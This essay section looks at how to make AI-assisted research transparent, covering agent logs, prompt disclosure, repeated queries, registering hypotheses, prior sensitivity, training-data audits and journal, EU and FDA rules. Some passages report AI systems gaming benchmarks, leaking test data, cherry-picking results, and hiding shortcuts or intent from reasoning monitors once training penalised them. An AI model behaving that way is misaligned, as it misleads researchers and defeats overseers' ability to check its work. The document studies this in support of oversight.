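Some evidence suggests that logs reveal faults that can't be seen in papers. Mo (2026), in *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm*, cites work by Luo and colleagues on two open-source systems that automate machine-learning research. The systems chose favourable benchmarks, let test data leak into training, misused measures of success and selected results after seeing them. Luo and colleagues needed the logs and code to detect these problems reliably. Mo wants research software to log everything automatically, because nobody can document afterwards what an agent did when it tried 10,000 settings overnight. She notes that no major journal requires such logs.

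*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, a 2026 paper, shows how thorough a log can be. Its research agent stores every call to a model with the response and cost, every input from a person, and every claim with its evidence and a label saying whether it is exploratory. A single command regenerates the reported numbers, tables and figures without calling any AI. All the local computing ran on one laptop. Keeping such a complete log would be harder in a fibrosis laboratory, where scientists also make decisions at the bench and in informal conversations.

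Binkyte and colleagues replace confidential passages in the log with a hash, a short string of characters calculated from the text. Changing even one letter of the text gives a different hash, so an auditor who later sees the original can confirm that it is the same text. They suggest tiers of access, in which a reviewer sees the settings and hashes while a trusted auditor sees redacted logs. They also warn that someone could alter a log afterwards to misrepresent how they had used AI. Depositing the log's hash with a journal on the day it was made would reveal any such change, but a scientist could still use a private account for questions they didn't want recorded.

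The main drawback of disclosing prompts is the time it takes. *Against mandatory prompt disclosure in AI-assisted scholarship* estimates that even modest use of a model over a writing project can produce dozens of conversations and hundreds of prompts. Finding, exporting and redacting them may take many hours, which could tempt otherwise honest researchers to disclose nothing. Binkyte and colleagues would reduce the work by leaving out exploratory uses and keeping exchanges that materially influence the results. But the chat that produced the 20 proteins was exploratory and also materially influenced the results, and it is the one a reader most needs. Binkyte and colleagues have demonstrated their approach only on drafting a literature review, and they haven't tested whether reviewers find the records useful.

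A referee who has to read a log of hundreds of prompts might reasonably want an AI system to search it, but journals tend to forbid this. PLOS's *Ethical Publishing Practice* tells reviewers and editors not to upload submissions to generative AI tools. The *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science* has an equally strict policy, which covers even parts of a manuscript (BJPS 2026). A journal that wanted referees to examine logs would have to give them its own secure tool.

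### Why the model's own explanation isn't enough

The log would probably contain the model's reasons for its ranking, such as "strong genetic evidence" for the third protein. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer. This text is not a reliable account of what produced the ranking, because a model can leave out things that affected its answer.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) reports that Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning during one training run. The model then discussed shortcuts openly 61 per cent less often, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Anyone relying on the written reasoning would have missed those shortcuts. Google cites this as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning. In *Monitoring Reasoning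 Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI had applied such a penalty deliberately, and their model learned to hide its intent while it kept gaming its coding tasks.

Both cases show that training can change a model's explanation without improving its behaviour, though neither measures how often a model omits something from its reasons for a scientific hypothesis. Ordinary post-training might have a similar effect, because raters would presumably prefer "strong genetic evidence" to "I have seen this protein in many papers", even when the second was closer to the truth.

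People give unreliable explanations too, but Mo points out that others can question a colleague and hold her to her answers. A model's later answers may not describe how it produced the first one any more accurately.

The laboratory can test the explanation instead. If the model ranked the protein third because of genetic evidence, then telling it that a large new study found no genetic link should push the protein down the list. If the protein stays third over many attempts, the stated reason probably had little to do with its rank. This tests only one reason, though, and the real one may be something nobody thinks to vary.

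### Asking again

Repeating the original question is cheaper still. It would take the laboratory an afternoon and cost a small sum in fees. One list shows only some of the proteins a model might name. A protein that appears in one list out of ten has a 90 per cent chance of being absent from a single list, but only a 12 per cent chance (0.9²⁰) of being absent from all of 20. So 20 repeats would reveal most of the proteins that narrowly missed the original list. If the third protein disappears when the scientists write "slow the disease" instead of "reduce scarring", they also know that its place depended on the wording.

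Asking other companies' models is harder to interpret. Suppose that two models each choose 20 proteins from 2,000 plausible ones. Random lists would have

20 × 20 / 2,000 = 0.2

proteins in common on average. If the two lists share 12, chance isn't the explanation, but the evidence for those proteins may be good or the models may have read the same papers. In the test of twelve models described earlier, *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* found that adding models increased the variety of hypotheses only a little. Disagreement is more useful here, because a protein that only one model favours deserves an explanation.

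Repeated querying cannot reveal a protein that every model omits. The results also go out of date because developers change commercial models, sometimes without announcing it. Mo recommends that researchers state the exact model version and access date in their papers, repeat the runs and report how much the answers varied.

### Registering hypotheses before the test

The laboratory could have tested all 20 proteins and published only the success. Suppose none of the 20 has anything to do with scarring, and the experiment gives a false positive 5 per cent of the time. The chance of at least one positive result is

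1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64 per cent

and the resulting paper would look the same as one from a laboratory that had tested a single protein.

*Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* recommends a central repository for registering all AI-generated hypotheses in advance. The fibrosis laboratory would deposit its 20 proteins in order, then add the result of each test. Readers could see the failures, and with entries from many laboratories they could work out how often a model's suggestions succeed. As calculated above, telling a good model from a poor one may take around 160 tests, far more than one laboratory can do.

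Medicine offers a precedent. In 2005 the ICMJE journals began to require registration of clinical trials as a condition of publication, and registrations rose quickly. But unlike trials, hypotheses cost almost nothing to produce. An agent could register all of the roughly 20,000 human proteins as treatments for fibrosis and later point to the ones that worked. Asking for a probability with each entry and scoring it against the result would discourage this. If 1 per cent of the proteins worked, an agent that had given each a 90 per cent chance would have an average squared error of 0.80, compared with 0.01 if it had given each a 1 per cent chance.

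Filling in the form takes little work, but publishing the list gives rivals 19 ideas. The laboratory could deposit a hash of the list and reveal the list a year or two later. A hash of a single protein's name wouldn't keep it secret, because anyone could hash all 20,000 names and find the match, so the scientists would need to add a long random string to the name before hashing it. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* uses a private form of registration, in which the agent commits its plans and choice of topic to the project's records before the experiments. That protects against changing the account afterwards, but it doesn't help outsiders find the projects that failed.

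A registry would miss any lists the scientists threw away before registering one. It also wouldn't show why the model chose these 20.

### Trying other priors

Suppose the work leads to a drug, and a small trial finds that patients' lung capacity improves by 4 points, with a standard error of 2. The analysts had asked a language model for a prior on the size of the effect, and it gave a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 2. A sensitivity analysis repeats the analysis with other priors.

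| Prior | Estimated effect | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| None (trial data only) | 4 | 0.1 to 7.9 |
| Model's: mean 6, standard deviation 2 | 5 | 2.2 to 7.8 |
| Sceptic's: mean 0, standard deviation 2 | 2 | −0.8 to 4.8 |

The drug clearly works under the model's prior but may not under the sceptic's. The extra calculations take minutes, so researchers have little excuse for omitting them. These calculations show how much the choice of prior affects the conclusion, but not which prior is right. The formula given earlier shows how far a biased prior shifts an estimate.

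For the original experiment on cells, the scientists could let readers supply their own prior. If the test comes out positive for 80 per cent of good targets and 5 per cent of bad ones, a positive result multiplies the odds that the protein is a good target by 16. A reader who gave it more than a 1 in 17 chance beforehand, about 6 per cent, should now think it more likely than not to be a good target. To be 90 per cent sure, she would need to have started at 36 per cent. A paper that reported these two thresholds wouldn't need to rely on the model's prior. Neither calculation provides any information about the other 19 proteins.

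In January 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance on Bayesian methods for trials of drugs and biological products. The agency asks companies to specify their prior in advance, justify it, and examine how much it affects the conclusion. The guidance mostly covers priors that draw on earlier trials and other data. In its 2010 guidance for medical devices, the agency warned that priors based on expert opinion can cause problems because its advisers may not agree with the experts. A prior from a language model would presumably meet the same objection, and the company couldn't bring in the experts to defend it. Even final FDA guidance isn't legally binding, but a company that ignores it risks having its application refused.

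### Open corpora and confidential audits

None of these methods examines the model's training. Researchers can get closer by using a model whose training data are public. The Allen Institute for AI publishes its OLMo models with their training text, their code and versions saved during training. It also offers a tool that searches the training text for passages that match an answer word for word.

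The fibrosis laboratory could ask OLMo its question, then count the training documents that mention each protein alongside fibrosis. If the ranking closely follows the counts, it may reflect how famous the proteins are. The scientists could also compare rankings from versions of the model before and after post-training to see at which stage the third protein rose.

The searches take few resources, but OLMo isn't the model that produced the original list, and it is less capable than the best commercial models. Its tendencies are at best a clue to theirs. A passage that matches an answer didn't necessarily cause it. Showing that it did would require retraining the model without the passage, which is affordable only for small models. The laboratory could have used an open model from the start, accepting weaker suggestions in exchange for being able to trace them.

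Examining the commercial model itself requires access to the developer's data. Auditors whom the developer didn't choose (for the reasons given in the last section) could work on the developer's computers and take away only figures agreed in advance. They could count the documents that link each protein to fibrosis and compare each protein's rank before and after post-training. Suppose the third protein had ranked fourteenth before post-training and had risen because of 200 examples from a company that sells compounds to block it. The auditors could discover this, but no laboratory experiment could reveal it. A leaning with no single source would be much harder to trace.

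An audit like this could take specialists weeks, so nobody would commission one for a single paper. It would make more sense to audit each major model once, with test questions from several fields, and again whenever the developer releases a new version. Laboratories that used the model could then cite the audit. It would also help to give each research agent a tracking number, like the serial number of a microscope, so that people could check whether papers that used it tended to contain a particular bias. Resnik, Hosseini and Pennock (2026) suggest this in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, but admit that it's hard to say when an agent that keeps changing is still the same one.

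### The rules in December 2026

Journals' rules apply to authors, and those of PLOS, an open-access publisher, are among the more demanding. Its *Ethical Publishing Practice* page requires authors to name the AI tools they used, describe how they used them and checked the output, and state which parts of the study the tools affected. If an author doesn't comply, PLOS may reject or retract the paper and may inform her employer. PLOS's *Research integrity and publication ethics* says the publisher brought its AI rules together in 2026 and clarified what authors must disclose, so the exact wording may have changed. The staff editors of PLOS Medicine (2026) explained the update on 2 December.

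PLOS requires that when a language model has helped to write the text, the hypotheses in it represent "the authors' own ideas", a rule that fits the fibrosis paper badly. Read literally, it would make it hard to report a target that the model had suggested. The sensible reading is that the authors must have examined the idea and be ready to defend it, but a nervous author could take the rule as a reason not to say where the idea came from.

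*Why AI Disclosure by Authors Still Matters for Capacity, Speed, and Quality* (Leung, 2026), written for the publisher JMIR, asks authors to describe AI tools in the methods section as rigorously as any other instrument. BJPS calls its policy precautionary and prefers to be too strict for now, partly because it sees philosophy as aiming at understanding and not just at producing truths. Under all these rules, authors can disclose only what they know. The Netherlands eScience Center's *Provenance in the age of AI* (2026) presents a machine-readable file format for AI declarations. If journals adopted it, funders could count how many fibrosis papers had relied on the same model.

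The rules on authorship are more settled. The ICMJE doesn't allow researchers to list an AI system as an author, and holds people responsible for what the system produces. Resnik and colleagues argued in October 2026 that this should remain so even when an agent does most of the work. They say that an author must be morally responsible for a paper, and that present agents lack the understanding and motivation this requires. The people who use an agent must therefore supervise it, disclose its contribution and answer for the research after publication.

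Resnik and colleagues consider the objection that a laboratory head isn't usually held fully responsible for a student's misconduct. They reply that an AI agent, unlike a student, can't be blamed, so if the user weren't answerable, nobody would be. American rules allow a finding of misconduct against someone who acted recklessly without intending to deceive, and they think that using AI to conduct research without reviewing its output would count as reckless. They accept that such a case would be unprecedented and that institutions would need guidance on distinguishing recklessness from negligence.

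This seems right for fabricated data or invented references, which the fibrosis scientists could catch by checking. It helps less with bias in the model's list of targets. Choosing a poor target isn't misconduct, and the scientists can't examine how the model came to prefer it. Resnik and colleagues would like disclosures to include an agent's training data, but a laboratory that uses a commercial model doesn't have that information.

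The European Commission's living guidelines on generative AI in research, first published in 2024, come closest to covering the choice of target. In them, the Commission asks researchers to say which tools they have used substantially, and mentions developing hypotheses as a use that could count as substantial. It also encourages researchers to share prompts and outputs where relevant, but the guidelines aren't binding.

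The EU's AI Act is binding on developers. Since August 2025, it has required companies that put a new general-purpose model on the European market to publish a summary of its training content. For models that were already on sale, companies have until August 2027. The Commission's template covers all stages of training, including post-training, but only in broad terms. Developers list large public datasets and the internet domains from which they collected the most text, and give the total amount in very wide ranges. For journal articles licensed from a publisher, they may disclose little more than that they have such licences and what type of content the licences cover. From the summary, the fibrosis scientists might learn that the developer had collected text from a large medical website, but not how many papers on their protein the model was trained on.

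The Act also exempts models and systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. A drug company that built a model only to find its own targets wouldn't have to publish anything about the training data. A general-purpose model doesn't become exempt just because a laboratory uses it for research. The duty to publish may also not apply to models that a developer keeps for purely internal use, which could include some of the most capable ones.

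The US FDA has a separate draft framework for judging whether AI used to support a drug application is credible. According to *Faster but Not Truer, Part 2*, the framework excludes drug discovery, so it wouldn't cover the choice of a protein. The paper also reports that only three of 1,391 documents from health technology assessments, which help decide whether a treatment is worth paying for, disclosed any use of AI.

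### What remains closed

The table sets these rules against the stages of prior formation.

| Stage | What outsiders get under present rules | What they don't get |
|---|---|---|
| Research and publication | Registration and results for many clinical trials | Most failed laboratory work |
| Choice of corpus | The EU summary | The texts, and how much of each field |
| Pretraining | Almost nothing | The model as it was before post-training |
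| Post-training | Broad types of data, in the EU summary | Examples, ratings and instructions to raters |
| Retrieval | At most, the name of the tool | Search results |
| Ranking | At most, a statement that AI helped | The discarded candidates |
| Prompt | Whatever authors choose to share | Instructions added by the developer |

Retrieval and ranking stay hidden mostly because nobody asks about them. Any journal could require the fibrosis scientists to attach their prompt and the full list of 20, which would take them minutes. That would be a sensible first step, because it takes much less work than a full log and lets readers see what the scientists passed over.

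Authors can't open a model's pretraining and post-training to examination, however willing they are. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, can demand technical documentation that covers how a developer selected its data. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to evaluate models itself and appoint independent experts to do so. But these powers are for checking compliance with the AI Act and investigating serious risks, and officials must keep what they see confidential. A tendency to favour well-known proteins is unlikely to count as a serious risk, so the scientists, their referees and their funder would have no way to make anyone investigate it.
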